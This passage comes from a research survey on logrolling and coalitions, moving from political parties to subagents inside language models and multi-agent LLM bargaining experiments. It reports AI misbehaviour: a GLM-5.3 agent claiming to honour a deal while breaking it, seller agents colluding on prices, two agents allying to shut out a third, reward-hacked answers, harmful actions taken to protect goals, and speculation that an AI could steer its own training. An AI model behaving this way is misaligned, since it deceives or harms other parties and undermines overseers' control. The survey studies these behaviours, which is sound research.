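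Radical-right parties can also influence policy without making a deal. Ellger and Klüver found in *Adopting restriction* that these parties affect what coalitions do even though they usually end up in opposition. Governing parties may toughen their immigration policies to avoid losing voters to the radical right. Albarello found no influence from opposition parties on governments' overall left–right positions, but a single scale could easily hide a change on one issue.

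There is much less systematic evidence about radical-left and small religious parties. Israel's ultra-Orthodox parties, the best-known religious example, have joined governments led by both the left and the right. Their main demands have been money for religious schools and exemptions from military service for religious students. They seem to win one-sided settlements on a few issues and leave most others to their partners.

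### Partners choose each other

These studies cover coalitions that parties were willing to join. In Martin and Vanberg's data, the minister's party was less than 1 point from the compromise on about 60% of bills, and more than 4 points away on only 10%. The distances are small partly because the minister's own position counts towards the compromise, and partly because parties tend to choose compatible partners. There is therefore little evidence about coalitions whose members are very far apart.

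Coalitions that would have adopted extreme policies may never have formed. If centrist parties refuse to govern with radicals who won't compromise, only the more accommodating radicals enter government. Studies of actual governments would then underestimate how far an extreme member could pull partners who couldn't exclude it. The members of a composite AI system usually can't exclude one another, because a designer puts them together, and they can't leave.

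Bias can also make the radical right look more influential than it is. Centre-right parties may invite it into government because they already want stricter immigration rules, in which case policy would move towards the radical party's position even if the party had no leverage. To compare similar governments, Röth and colleagues gave more weight to those that resembled the ones with radical-right support, but this corrects only for differences they could measure.

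The parties' positions are uncertain too. The left–right scale that Albarello used compares how much of a manifesto supports left-wing and right-wing aims, so a party can seem to move just by changing how much it writes about each topic. A party with strict views on immigration and centrist views on welfare may score as moderate overall. Expert surveys separate the issues better, but Martin and Vanberg had only two to cover about twenty years.

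### When policy drifts

The evidence that policy drifts toward an extreme party is strongest in areas where that party is in charge and its partners can't effectively inspect or amend its policies. The equivalent in an AI system might be an agent that alone decides who gets access to a database, while the other agents see only its summaries. Letting the other agents review its decisions should reduce the drift, but it may respond by shelving changes they want.

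Drift is also plausible when a coalition needs the votes of a party that cares mostly about one issue, even if that party runs no ministry. Support for this comes from bargaining theory and from cases like Denmark, where it is hard to tell how much of the policy the partners conceded and how much they already wanted. If Albarello's estimates are right, an extreme party that leads the government should have even more influence.

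There is no good evidence that an extreme partner usually moves a coalition towards its position on every issue. Such a partner may even restrain the others, as the radical right seems to have done on some welfare cuts.

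## Can a single model contain a coalition of subagents?

To show that a single AI model contains a coalition, researchers would first have to show that it contains separate subagents. In his theory of coalitional agency, Richard Ngo assumes that such subagents exist and asks how they would behave. He and two colleagues have since developed a mathematical account of how a model could combine conflicting tendencies, but it does not include trades between them. Experiments have found conflicting tendencies inside models, but there is no good evidence yet that one tendency gives way on one issue in return for getting its way on another.

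### Goals that bargain

Ngo had argued that as AI systems become more intelligent, their goals may become simpler and more unified, until each system maximises something people would find worthless, such as the number of tiny squiggles in the universe. In *Coalitional agency*, he considers how an AI's existing goals might resist this. He makes three assumptions:

- Each goal acts as a subagent that understands its situation and protects its own interests, including its own survival.
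- The agent also has a goal of making its other goals simpler and more systematic. Bargaining between this goal and the others shapes how they change.
- Outside incentives don't dominate the agent's behaviour, but they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily goals can make binding deals.

Goals may have to change as an agent learns. Ngo's example is a medieval believer whose main goal is to get his soul into heaven. If he discovers that souls don't exist, he could drop the goal or adapt it, perhaps into avoiding torture while he is alive.

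A goal's future influence in a coalition depends partly on the influence it already has. Ngo expects that even "dumb" subagents that locked in influence early may keep a lot of it after others become far more intelligent. He compares them to his childhood goals, which still affect what he does. Lock-in could keep a coalition moderate by stopping a new, more capable goal from taking over, but it would protect an extreme early goal equally well, just as vetoes protect an extreme default.

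People outside the agent can also change the balance of power among its subagents. Ngo suggests that a subagent that shares human aims might gain influence because it could warn people about the others, even if it never does. This option gives it a better fallback than the others have if bargaining fails.

Ngo himself calls the theory speculative and raises objections to each assumption. He finds it plausible that a subagent corresponding to a broad worldview could understand its situation, but less plausible that simpler subagents could. Training may change an AI's goals without the subagents' consent, although he thinks a capable AI could eventually influence its own training, for example by choosing the data or persuading people to change the process.

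It is also unclear what would make deals between goals binding. An agent may later want to break a costly promise that it made when it was badly mistaken. Ngo tentatively suggests that an agent that breaks its past promises gives its future self a reason to break its present ones, so many agents may settle on keeping their promises.

### Would a coalition last, and would it matter?

Critics doubt that such a coalition would be stable, because its subagents could choose a leader at random and then act as a single agent with the leader's goal. Ngo replies that this would waste most of the gains from cooperating. He is right if the subagents have different priorities. In the earlier bargain over testing, logging and access, a coin toss for control would give each agent an average of 50 points, compared with 75 from the trade. But if they all want the same thing and value it linearly, as Alice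 and Bob do with their cake, they lose nothing on average by tossing a coin. Wentworth's vetoing subagents could also merge into a single agent by signing contracts.

Coalitions may also make decisions badly. The economist Robin Hanson has written about how organisations decay when the boundaries between their parts break down. Ngo concedes that a coalition invites this problem by letting many subagents weigh in on every decision. He considers giving each subagent a clearly separate remit, but the coalition would then resemble a cabinet in which each minister controls one field, with the same risk of one-sided policies. He also considers reorganising the subagents from time to time, but they would have little reason to trust a reorganisation imposed from above.

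A more basic objection is that the theory adds nothing, because a single agent could consult several points of view and then do whatever their coalition would have endorsed. Ngo compares describing a coalition this way to describing a company as a set of contracts between individuals, which is possible but makes it hard to see things like political battles over company policy.

The comparison works only if the subagents have some power of their own. If an agent merely consults a point of view, it can ignore that view without consequence, so the view provides no basis for logrolling. Experiments are needed to determine whether tendencies inside a model have this kind of power.

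### Members as probability distributions

Lee, Ngo and colleagues treat each member as a probability distribution over outcomes. They assume that a member favours the outcomes it gives high probability to. A hungry agent, for example, gives high probability to getting food. A member's welfare from an outcome is the natural logarithm of the probability it gave that outcome. They chose this measure because developers train language models to maximise the log-probability of text.

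They compare two ways of combining members. Linear pooling takes a weighted average of the members' probabilities. Logarithmic pooling multiplies them:

*P*(*o*) = *P*<sub>1</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × *P*<sub>2</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup> × … / *Z*

Here *o* is an outcome, the weights β add up to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose two members with equal weights must choose between options A, B and C. Member 1 strongly prefers A, member 2 strongly prefers B, and both can tolerate C.

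| | A | B | C | Expected welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 alone | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.28 | −0.68 for member 1 |
| Member 2 alone | 0.02 | 0.70 | 0.28 | −0.68 for member 2 |
| Linear pool | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.28 | −1.89 for each |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.54 | −1.67 for each |

Linear pooling is the same as picking a member at random and letting it decide. Logarithmic pooling gives A and B each a score of √(0.70 × 0.02), or about 0.12, while C's score stays at 0.28. After rescaling, the system picks C more than half the time, although neither member ranks it first.

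Logarithmic pooling therefore gives each member a soft veto, which becomes complete if the member gives an option zero probability. If each member cut the other's favourite from 0.02 to 0.0001 and added the difference to its own, C's share would rise to 94%. Under linear pooling, it would stay at 28%.

A soft veto also rewards hostility. If only member 1 made this change, the pool would give A 29%, B 2% and C 69%. Member 1 would almost eliminate the option it dislikes and make its favourite more likely.

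An option that both agents tolerate need not be moderate. Suppose the coding agent assigns 95% probability to skipping tests and, independently, 60% to opening the database. The reviewing agent assigns 60% to keeping the tests and, independently, 95% to closing the database. Each agent then assigns 57% to getting its way on both issues and 38% to the logroll, which skips the tests and closes the database. A logarithmic pool with equal weights assigns the logroll 61%. The pool therefore favours the same one-sided settlement that a vote trade would produce, without any bargaining. Researchers who saw this pattern in a model's behaviour could not infer that its parts had made a deal.

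### When can every member gain?

Lee and colleagues ask when pooling can leave every member strictly better off than acting alone. They prove that:

- with only two possible outcomes, no logarithmic pool can do this for two members who disagree;
- linear pooling can never do it, however many outcomes there are;
- with three or more outcomes, some logarithmic pools can;
- some groups of members can't all gain from logarithmic pooling, whatever their weights.

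With two outcomes, the pooled probability always lies between the members' own, so both members are worse off if they favour different outcomes, and the more certain member is worse off if they favour the same outcome. Linear pooling fails because mixing the members' distributions makes the result less certain than the members are on average, which lowers welfare by this measure.

The proof that everyone can gain uses members who already nearly agree. Suppose one member's probabilities are 0.95, 0.04 and 0.01, and another's are 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04. With equal weights, the logarithmic pool is about 0.96, 0.02 and 0.02, and each member's welfare rises from −0.224 to −0.207. Both gain because the pool gives their shared favourite a higher probability than either of them did. A member's welfare, measured this way, is always highest when its favourite is certain. Member 1 in the earlier example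 would get −0.36 if the system always chose A, compared with −0.68 from its own distribution.

Logarithmic pooling can therefore give an outcome a higher probability than any member gave it, which averaging never does. In the example with A, B and C, it raised the probability of the compromise from 28% to 54%. If the members all favoured the same extreme outcome, pooling could make that outcome more likely too.

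The theorems show little about whether members could gain from a logroll, because they compare the pool with each member acting alone. Members of a coalition usually can't act alone, so they compare a deal with what would happen without one. In the example with tests and the database, pooling lowers each agent's welfare from −0.87, when it acts alone, to −1.52. But if a coin toss would otherwise decide which agent had control, each could expect only −1.79, and both would prefer the pool.

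Lee and colleagues also prove that a member can gain from pooling while one of its subagents loses, much as a political party can benefit from joining a government even if doing so makes one of the party's factions worse off.

Adding up the scores that a language model gives to possible next words is the same as logarithmic pooling, so the mathematics applies very widely. Fitting the formula is therefore weak evidence that a model contains a coalition, because the parts that fit need not have goals.

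### Luigi and Waluigi

The Alignment Forum post *The Waluigi Effect* describes how users can easily prompt a chatbot to switch to the opposite personality. A character who loves croissants may say it hates them, or a hero may turn out to be a villain. The name comes from Waluigi, the villainous counterpart of Luigi in Nintendo's video games. A stronger version of the claim is that training a model to be helpful makes it easier to bring out the opposite.

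Lee and colleagues describe Luigi as a helpful persona inside the model and Waluigi as one that pushes in the opposite direction. If a developer gives Luigi more weight but the model's overall behaviour has to stay nearly the same, something else must offset the change.

Suppose Luigi and Waluigi push behaviour equally hard in opposite directions, and a neutral persona pushes it neither way. Luigi's weight rises by 0.10, but behaviour can shift no more than it would if Luigi alone gained 0.04. Waluigi's weight must then rise by at least 0.06, so the neutral persona loses at least 0.16.

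But the offset could come from other personas. If the model had a second helpful persona like Luigi, that persona could lose 0.06 and the neutral one 0.04, and Waluigi would gain nothing. Lee and colleagues' general formula allows for this. They also describe a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposing persona and none of the others loses weight. That case can't occur, because the weights must add up to 1, so Luigi's gain would have to come from Waluigi.

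The result also depends on a limit on how much the model's behaviour may change, which Lee and colleagues assume because fine-tuning often keeps a model close to its earlier version. But a developer who strengthens a helpful persona usually wants behaviour to change. If the limit allows as much change as Luigi's extra weight implies, Waluigi need not grow.

Lee and colleagues propose bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it. They prove that this reduces the probability of bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone does, when both methods change the model by the same small amount. They present the analysis as a theoretical baseline and do not claim to have located either persona inside a real model.

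Even on this account, Luigi and Waluigi make no deal. Waluigi gains weight because of a limit on the whole model, and Luigi gets nothing in return. One simpler explanation, listed in LessWrong's *Waluigi Effect*, is that the training data contains many stories about characters who turn out to have been evil all along. *Thoughts on the Waluigi Effect* expresses doubt that the stronger version of the effect holds for simple, desirable traits that are already in the training data.

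### What experiments have found inside models

In an exchange, a tendency yields on one issue because it prevails on another. If researchers removed that gain, the concession should stop. The studies below did not test for this. They found tendencies that interfere with each other, or one that overrides the rest.

*Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (Tanwar and Atanasova, 2026) comes closest to studying two objectives inside one model. A reward model scores answers so that a language model can learn from the scores. Tanwar and Atanasova trained 54 small reward models on examples of helpfulness, harmlessness or both. The table shows how often each kind of model picked the right answer on four of their tests.

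| Test | Harmlessness only | Helpfulness only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy ordinary instructions | 18% | 87% | 88% |
| Refusing offensive requests | 99% | 19% | 87% |
| Refusing dangerous requests | 96% | 0% | 42% |
| Rejecting answers that only seem helpful | 74% | 23% | 21% |

The top two rows resemble a logroll because helpfulness prevails on ordinary instructions and harmlessness on offensive requests. But training on both sets of examples could produce this pattern without a trade, as pooling did with the tests and the database. The other rows fit a trade less well. On dangerous requests, the combined models fell between the two kinds of specialised model. On answers that only seem helpful, they did as badly as the models trained on helpfulness alone.

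Tanwar and Atanasova then switched off the neurons that were most active for each objective. In the harmlessness-only models, switching off the harmlessness neurons lowered accuracy on harmlessness tests by 12 points and slightly raised it on helpfulness tests. In the helpfulness-only models, switching off the helpfulness neurons lowered accuracy on helpfulness tests by 7 points and raised it on harmlessness tests by about 5.

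The two objectives shared about half of their important neurons. Copying the activity of these neurons from the two kinds of specialised model into the combined models tended to push harmlessness test results in opposite directions, but had almost no effect on helpfulness test results. This is good evidence that the objectives interfered with each other in small models, but there were no apparent concessions between them.

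Larger language models also contain signals that influence which value wins. Che and Wu (2026), in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, studied conflicts between ten values, such as honesty, privacy and helpfulness, in five models. A single direction in a model's internal activity helped predict the winner, even for pairs of values the researchers had not used to find it. In Qwen2.5-7B, pushing the activity either way along this direction shifted the balance as intended for all eight pairs they tested. The average swing was 42.8 points on the judge's scale, compared with 3.2 for random directions.

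This looks more like a single adjustable setting than several negotiating subagents, although adjusting it worked less well for conflicts between protective values, such as privacy and fairness. Each request set only two values against each other, so the study couldn't have detected a trade across several issues.

Other tests are designed so that no trade is possible. In *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (2026), a model's only options are to take a harmful action or lose its goal. There was also nothing to trade in an episode from Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4.6. The model worked out that the answer to a mathematics problem was 24, but faulty rewards in training had taught it to answer 48. It went back and forth between the two and finally gave the wrong answer.

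Sometimes one tendency spreads across a model's behaviour, again without any trade with other tendencies. According to OpenAI, training a model on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it misbehave much more broadly, and retraining it on correct information can push it back towards good behaviour. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026) traced this effect in Qwen2.5-32B to a direction in the model's internal activity. Copying that direction into another model, which shared only Qwen2.5-32B's early training, made 2.8% of the second model's answers misaligned.

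The written reasoning of some models contains more compromise. Kim and colleagues found that the share of reasoning that reconciled conflicting viewpoints was 19 percentage points higher in DeepSeek-R1 than in a comparable model without reasoning training. While rewriting a sentence, for example, DeepSeek-R1 wrote an objection to adding an idea that wasn't in the original, then chose "hurled" because "cast" could sound too weak. But as in the clashes described earlier, these viewpoints serve the same goal, so there is nothing to trade between them.

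Even if researchers observed an exchange, they would have difficulty establishing that the objectives belonged to the model. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) points out that an objective that seems to drive a model's behaviour may come entirely from outside it, and reports that no known deception experiment has settled whether it does. This is a serious problem for theories about what models really want, but it matters less for predicting logrolls, because an objective that comes from a prompt can still give an agent something to bargain for.

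## Do language-model agents trade concessions and form coalitions?

Language-model agents make deals when they have to share something. They promise to return favours, form lasting alliances and sometimes shut out other agents. Researchers have seen far fewer trades across issues, partly because most experiments give the agents only one thing to bargain over. Few experiments measure what would have happened without the deals, so there is also little evidence on whether the deals leave the agents better off.

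### Five coding agents and one machine

The most detailed record of such deals comes from SCARCE, the experiment in which coding agents share one machine. Kumar and colleagues gave each of five agents a different program to reconstruct, 25 minutes to do it, and 1,000 credits to bid for machine time. In each round of bargaining, each agent states its bid and the place it wants in the queue. The agents can then message one another privately before each votes by ranking the whole queue.

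Kumar and colleagues told the agents to base the order mainly on the bids, but some models also developed other rules. Language-model judges labelled the tactics in each round. For four of the eight models, the table shows the share of rounds in which the model used each relevant tactic.

| Model | Returning favours | Forming a coalition | Excluding others | Logrolling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 19% | 14% | 2% | 3% |
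| Kimi K3 | 13% | 10% | 3% | – |
| GLM-5.3 | 18% | 27% | – | – |
| GLM-5.2 | 21% | 16% | 6% | – |

The other four models, which are older or smaller, did almost none of this.

"Logrolling" here mostly means offering information in exchange for a better place in the queue. Some deals under other labels are closer to vote trades. In one round, a GLM-5.3 agent was going to be last in the queue whatever happened. It offered to rank a second agent above a third in exchange for the second agent's support in a later round. It was trading a vote it didn't need for one it might need later, and the deal would have given the third agent a worse place. But the second agent also made a deal with the third, letting it go ahead in exchange for its backing in the next round.

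The coalitions were open agreements to cooperate over several rounds, for instance by taking turns at the front. A coalition counted as exclusionary if an agent favoured its ally over a rival with a similar request. GLM-5.3 agents formed no coalitions when they could not remember earlier rounds. Even with memory, alliances tended to weaken as a run went on and the agents started to outbid one another. In one set of runs, the median winning bid rose from 350 to 625 credits with GLM-5.3 and from 300 to 875 with Kimi K3.

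Nothing forced the agents to keep their promises. One GLM-5.3 agent had agreed to let another go first the next time they tied, and when they tied, it wrote in its private reasoning that it was honouring the deal in full. But in the same round it asked the other agent to let it go first and told a third agent that it was ranking itself at the top. Labels based on what agents write may therefore overstate how reliably agents keep deals.

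We don't know whether the bargaining and alliances helped or hurt the group's work. No model completed a single program in its first attempt, and Kumar and colleagues did not compare the agents' bargaining with a central scheduler. The alliances don't seem to have given any one agent lasting control, at least in the three models with figures. In those models, the agent that came first most often took 25% to 28% of first places. An equal split would have given each of the five agents 20%.

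### A simulated coalition government

*Digital Pantheon* (Van Mulders, Bogaert and Van den Poel, 2026) simulated the coalition talks that followed the 2019 election in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium. The nationalist N-VA, the Christian democratic CD&V and the liberal Open Vld formed the real government. The researchers trained a version of the model Gemma 3 on each party's manifesto, first to speak as the party and then to prefer the party's answers to neutral or opposing ones.

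The simulated talks cover 22 policy topics. Over four rounds, the parties state their positions and a broker drafts and revises an agreement. The broker is N-VA's own model, instructed to act neutrally. In early tests, a broker without party training favoured the moderate parties, even when it was given each party's voting power. The researchers chose the N-VA version because it preserved the largest party's leverage. The results therefore depend heavily on which model writes the drafts.

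Another model, Qwen3.6, then compared each clause of the final agreement with the parties' opening positions and manifestos.

| Origin of the clause | Share of clauses |
|---|---|
| One party's manifesto, unchanged | 43.7% |
| One party's manifesto, weakened | 13.7% |
| Competing manifestos, combined | 13.7% |
| A party's opening position, but no manifesto | 6.8% |
| None of these | 22.1% |

A clause that blends two parties' demands is a compromise, though Van Mulders and colleagues call it logrolling. A logroll would more likely produce two unchanged clauses from different parties on different topics. The method can't identify these trades because it doesn't record whether a party accepted one clause in exchange for another.

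To measure influence, the researchers gave a party three points for an unchanged clause, two for a weakened one and one for a share in a combined clause. N-VA received 40% of the points with 50% of the coalition's seats, CD&V 32% with 27%, and Open Vld 28% with 23%. The smaller parties therefore did better than their size would suggest, as in Albarello's estimates for real coalitions. But the score gives a clause on animal welfare the same weight as one on education.

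Van Mulders and colleagues checked whether each clause of the simulated agreement also appeared in the real one, but did not measure whether the simulated agreement was more or less extreme. About 10% of the clauses did appear, 36% did in part and 54% did not, mostly because the models had invented budgets, percentages or deadlines. In two cases they describe, the simulated agreement contradicted the real one. It strengthened the equality body Unia, which the real agreement wound down, and it made a means test for social housing voluntary, where the real agreement made it compulsory. The simulated coalition was milder in both cases, but two examples can't establish a general tendency. Researchers could test whether simulated agreements are more extreme by placing the manifestos and both agreements on the same policy scales.

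### Mediators that write compromises

A broker that drafts proposals may also help a group agree faster. *AI-Generated Compromises for Coalition Formation* tests this with 10 to 1,000 simulated participants, each of whom has an ideal sentence about how to deal with global warming. A program converts sentences into lists of numbers to measure how far apart any two are. A mediator built on GPT-3.5 repeatedly picks two groups and proposes a sentence that both might accept, until one group contains a majority of the participants.

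With the best methods, the mediator wrote ten sentences and proposed the one closest to a weighted average of the two groups' positions. It reached a majority in about five rounds on average, compared with 7.5 when it wrote only one sentence and about 42 when it proposed random sentences.

The participants in this study follow a fixed rule based on distance, with some randomness in certain versions, and are not models that negotiate. They have nothing to trade because they are settling a single sentence. The study is more informative about agenda setting. Briman and colleagues could make the mediator start with groups near the centre or far from it. Starting far from the centre led to final sentences that were, on average, further from what their own supporters wanted. Briman and colleagues don't report how well the final sentences suited participants outside the majority.

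### Trading chips for money

Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, used a trading game in which each player's gains are easy to measure. Three players each start with ten chips of every colour. A green chip is worth $0.50 to everyone, but each player has private values, between $0.10 and $1.00, for the other colours. Players take turns offering chips of one colour for chips of another. The other two decide at the same time whether to accept, and if both do, the computer picks one at random to complete the trade. After nine offers, each player earns the increase in the value of their chips.

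The researchers paid 216 people to play in groups of three. They then gave the same starting positions to groups of GPT-4o agents, groups of Gemini 1.5 Pro agents, and groups of statistical agents that estimate the other players' values from their replies. With three colours, the GPT-4o groups achieved 62% of the largest possible joint gain and the people achieved 59%. Across versions with two, three and four colours, the statistical agents achieved 74% to 80% and the Gemini groups 42% to 45%.

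GPT-4o and the people reached similar totals in different ways. People tended to offer equal numbers of chips. GPT-4o often offered many chips for a few, sometimes at a loss to itself, and the other GPT-4o agents usually accepted. It also tended to give away chips early that it could have traded on better terms later. The statistical agents asked for more than they gave, and the others often refused.

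Chip values are linear, so the trades with the largest joint gain tend to give each colour to the agent that values it most. Agents that miss some of these gains may end up with a more even division than better bargainers would. Both language models date from 2024, and current models may come closer to the efficient, one-sided result.

This game can't produce the vote-trading paradox, because a trade between two players leaves the third player's chips unchanged.

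### An alliance against a third agent

In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied deals that do affect an outsider. Three agents, A, B and C, share one processor. Each has a job with a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. The first 20 hours of processor time cost $30 an hour, and later hours cost $150 each. Each agent starts with $180, just enough to run the first stage at the low price, and earns $500 for completing that stage. The queue begins in the order A, B, C, and an agent that has just finished a stage may move one other agent to the front.

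In four of six trials, A used this power to move C ahead of B, and it never used it to help B. In some trials, A described C as an ally, and in others it aimed to unsettle its competitors without losing anything itself. C usually returned the favour. When they could do favours without losing anything, A and C tended to take turns until they had used all 20 cheap hours. Both finished their jobs, but B could not afford to start.

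Huang and colleagues did not run a version without favours, but the result can be worked out from the rules. Each agent would complete its first stage, using 18 of the 20 cheap hours in total. The remaining two hours would be too few for a second stage, and no agent could afford one at the higher price, so no job would be finished. The alliance between A and C finished two jobs, the most that 20 cheap hours allow. This was very bad for B but not Pareto inferior to having no deals, since A and C both got what they wanted.

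When each favour cost $80, the alliance was less stable. A finished its job and then had no reason to pay to help C, which completed only its first stage. With the fee, the allies used up all the cheap hours in fewer trials, but more work was left undone.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether three sellers would keep prices high without being told to. They counted a run as collusion if prices rose over ten rounds or stayed at 15 or more, when each unit cost 10 to supply. This happened in one of five runs with basic instructions, none of five when the instructions also advised the sellers to value long-term returns, and three of five when the sellers also had a patient, long-term persona. Five runs per condition are too few to establish that the persona made the difference.

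### Testing the vote-trading paradox

No experiment seems to have reproduced the vote-trading paradox with AI agents. A convincing test would give the agents fixed payoffs, let them trade votes that affect everyone, make at least some of the trades binding, and compare the result with the result without trades. Each of the studies above lacks at least one of these features.

| Study | Source of preferences | Are deals binding? | Comparison with no deals |
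|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues | Assigned tasks and deadlines | No | None |
| Van Mulders and colleagues | Training on party manifestos | No | None |
| Briman and colleagues | Assigned ideal sentences | No deals between participants | Status quo |
| Qian and colleagues | Assigned chip values | Yes | Value of the starting chips |
| Huang and colleagues, processor | Assigned costs and rewards | No, C can decline to return a favour | None |

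Other experiments come close to testing vote trading. Ali assigned payoffs and compared each result with the default, but his representatives voted on only one plan, so they had no second vote to trade. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), agents elect a manager every five rounds and candidates can privately offer deals to individual voters, but each election is also a single vote. Onami, Takayanagi and colleagues (2026) simulate legislators voting on many bills in *PoliticalSim*, but they study interest groups that offer money for votes and do not measure trades between legislators.

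The simplest test would use the committee that Riker and Brams designed, with three agents and six proposals. Each agent would know everyone's payoffs and be told to maximise its own. Pairs of agents could message each other and agree to exchange votes, which a program would transfer immediately. At the end, the program would cast each vote in the interest of the agent holding it. Researchers should rename and reorder the proposals and rescale the payoffs, because the original example may be in the models' training data.

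A second committee would show whether the agents understand the side effects of their trades. It would be identical to the first, except that every payoff of −4 becomes −8. The three trades that hurt everyone in the first committee would then help everyone.

| Trades | Payoffs in the original committee | Payoffs in the second committee |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 2, 2 | −6, −6, −6 |
| Each pair trades once | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |
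| Members 2 and 3 trade twice | −8, 5, 5 | −16, 5, 5 |

In the second committee, the two traders in each trade gain 6 each instead of 2, and the outsider still loses 6, so every member gains 6 overall instead of losing 2. With payoffs of −5, the gains and losses would cancel out.

If agents traded equally often in both committees, they would probably be ignoring the side effects. If they traded in neither, they might be passive, like many of the agents in the shared-budget experiment by Paliskara and colleagues. Trading in the original committee would sometimes make sense, since members 2 and 3 can each reach 5 by making two deals with each other. The researchers would therefore need to record who traded with whom as well as the final payoffs. They could also compare the agents with a simple program that accepts every immediately profitable trade.

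Each committee should play under three rules: no trades, promises that agents can break, and binding trades. In McKelvey and Ordeshook's study of people, the paradox, in which vote trading leaves everyone worse off, largely disappeared when nobody could make a binding commitment. AI agents could be different, because some recent models in SCARCE kept promises that nobody enforced, even when doing so left them worse off. If they did the same with votes, the paradox could occur without binding trades.

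## Do groups of language-model agents become more extreme than their members?

Groups of language-model agents sometimes reach more extreme results than their members would alone, but they often compromise instead. When they do become more extreme, the evidence points to persuasion, shared bias or neglect more than to deals. Most experiments gave the agents a single question or a common goal, which left them little to trade.

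### Four causes that can look alike

Suppose a reviewing agent wants thorough testing, talks to a coding agent, and then agrees to almost no tests. The table lists four possible explanations, each with a change that should bring the tests back if that explanation is right.

| Cause | What happened | What should bring the tests back |
|---|---|---|
| Deal | The reviewing agent gave way on testing to get its way on database access | Taking database access off the agenda |
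| Persuasion | The coding agent's arguments changed the reviewing agent's mind | Stopping the agents from exchanging arguments |
| Shared bias | Both agents run on the same model, which favours few tests whatever its role | Using a model with different leanings |
| Neglect | Each agent assumed the other was responsible for testing | Making one agent responsible |

Reading the agents' messages may not show which explanation is right, because an agent that has made a deal can defend it with arguments about software, and an agent that neglected the tests may never mention them. Researchers can get better evidence by changing one condition and checking whether the result changes.

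Agents can also do badly together simply because they are too alike. In an experiment from *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), each of nine agents could request resource A, request resource B, or wait. A group finished all eight of its jobs only if at least six agents chose A and at least two chose B. In some groups, all nine agents saw the same number, while in others each agent saw a different one. Across 24 groups, using different numbers barely changed the total requests for A (158 instead of 160), but it varied the choices within groups enough for nine of the 24 to finish every job.

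### Confidence beyond the starting range

Simple models of opinion assume that people move towards the average of what others think. Suppose three agents give a patient a 0.50, 0.60 and 0.70 probability of having Covid, and each moves halfway towards one neighbour. After one round, their probabilities might be 0.60, 0.55 and 0.65. An average always lies within the range of the numbers averaged, so no agent can go above 0.70 or below 0.50. The same limit applies if each agent keeps giving some weight to its starting opinion. When there are several possible answers, the agents' beliefs stay within the set of all averages of their starting beliefs, which is called the convex hull.

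Pokharel and Dantu (2026) found in *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* that discussions between language models can break this limit. They gave three copies of a model a patient's symptoms and a list of 42 diseases. Each agent named the five most likely diseases with probabilities, then revised its answer five times, each time after seeing one neighbour's previous answer. They ran ten cases three times with each of three open-weight models, for 90 runs in total. In one run with Llama-3.1-70B, the probability of Covid, the correct diagnosis, rose from 0.60 to 0.93, well above any agent's starting estimate.

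| Model | Runs in which confidence in the correct answer rose more than 0.10 above the starting range | Average rise above the range | Runs ending with the correct disease ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77% | 0.22 | 43% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23% | 0.08 | 57% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 27% | 0.07 | 57% |

Small rises are weak evidence that a group became more extreme. With a threshold of 0.02 instead of 0.10, all three models went above the starting range in about 75% of runs, but chance could produce a similar result. Each run contains three starting estimates and fifteen later ones, so if the estimates only fluctuated at random, the highest would come after the start five times out of six. Llama's larger rises are better evidence, although its estimates also fluctuated more than the other models'.

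Pokharel and Dantu's explanation is that each agent has a hidden belief, or anchor, that keeps pulling on its stated opinion:

new opinion = old opinion + α × (neighbour's opinion − old opinion) + β × (anchor − old opinion)

They estimated β at about a third for all three models. Suppose three agents all start at 0.60 and have anchors at 0.95. Because they agree, their neighbours' opinions don't move them, but each agent closes a third of the remaining gap to 0.95 every round and reaches about 0.90 after five rounds.

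For Llama, anchors estimated from two runs of a case helped predict the third. They explained about 44% of the variation in how opinions changed, compared with 5% for models based on averaging alone. For Qwen3-32B the anchors added nothing on average, and for gpt-oss-20b they made the predictions much worse. Pokharel and Dantu inferred the anchors from the agents' answers and did not look for them inside the language models. If the anchors are real, they are a form of shared bias, since all three agents are copies of one model.

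The rises were also in the probability of the correct diagnosis, which isn't a harmful kind of extreme. A group can reasonably become more confident than any member was at first, as when two doctors who have run different tests find that they both suspect Covid. But these agents had all read the same symptoms, so their agreement was weak evidence. Llama's groups, which moved the most, least often ranked the correct disease first.

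### Mixed evidence on polarisation

Psychologists say a group polarises when discussion moves its members further in the direction they already leaned. Experiments with language models have found large shifts in some groups and almost none in others.

In *Many LLMs Are More Utilitarian Than One*, Keshmirian, Baltaji and colleagues (2025) asked six models to rate moral dilemmas from 1 to 7. Higher ratings meant it was more acceptable to break a moral rule for the greater good, for example by pushing one person to their death to save five. Each model rated the dilemmas alone and then in groups of two or three copies of itself, which discussed each dilemma for six rounds and tried to reach a shared judgment.

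For dilemmas involving direct, personal harm, the odds of a higher rating were about 1.8 times as high when models answered in groups as when they answered alone. The odds did not change significantly for dilemmas involving indirect harm, such as flipping a switch that kills one person and saves several. The shift also varied by model, with odds about 5.2 times as high in groups for Gemma 3 and 1.8 times as high for GPT-4.1. The effect for GPT-4.1 was statistically significant only in groups of three.

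Human groups also shift towards accepting harm, apparently because they become more sensitive to consequences. The groups of models instead gave less weight to moral rules or became more impartial between strangers and people close to them. Trading between members can't easily explain this, because the members were copies of one model with no conflicting goals and discussed one dilemma at a time. The shift counts as polarisation only for models that already leaned towards accepting the harm.

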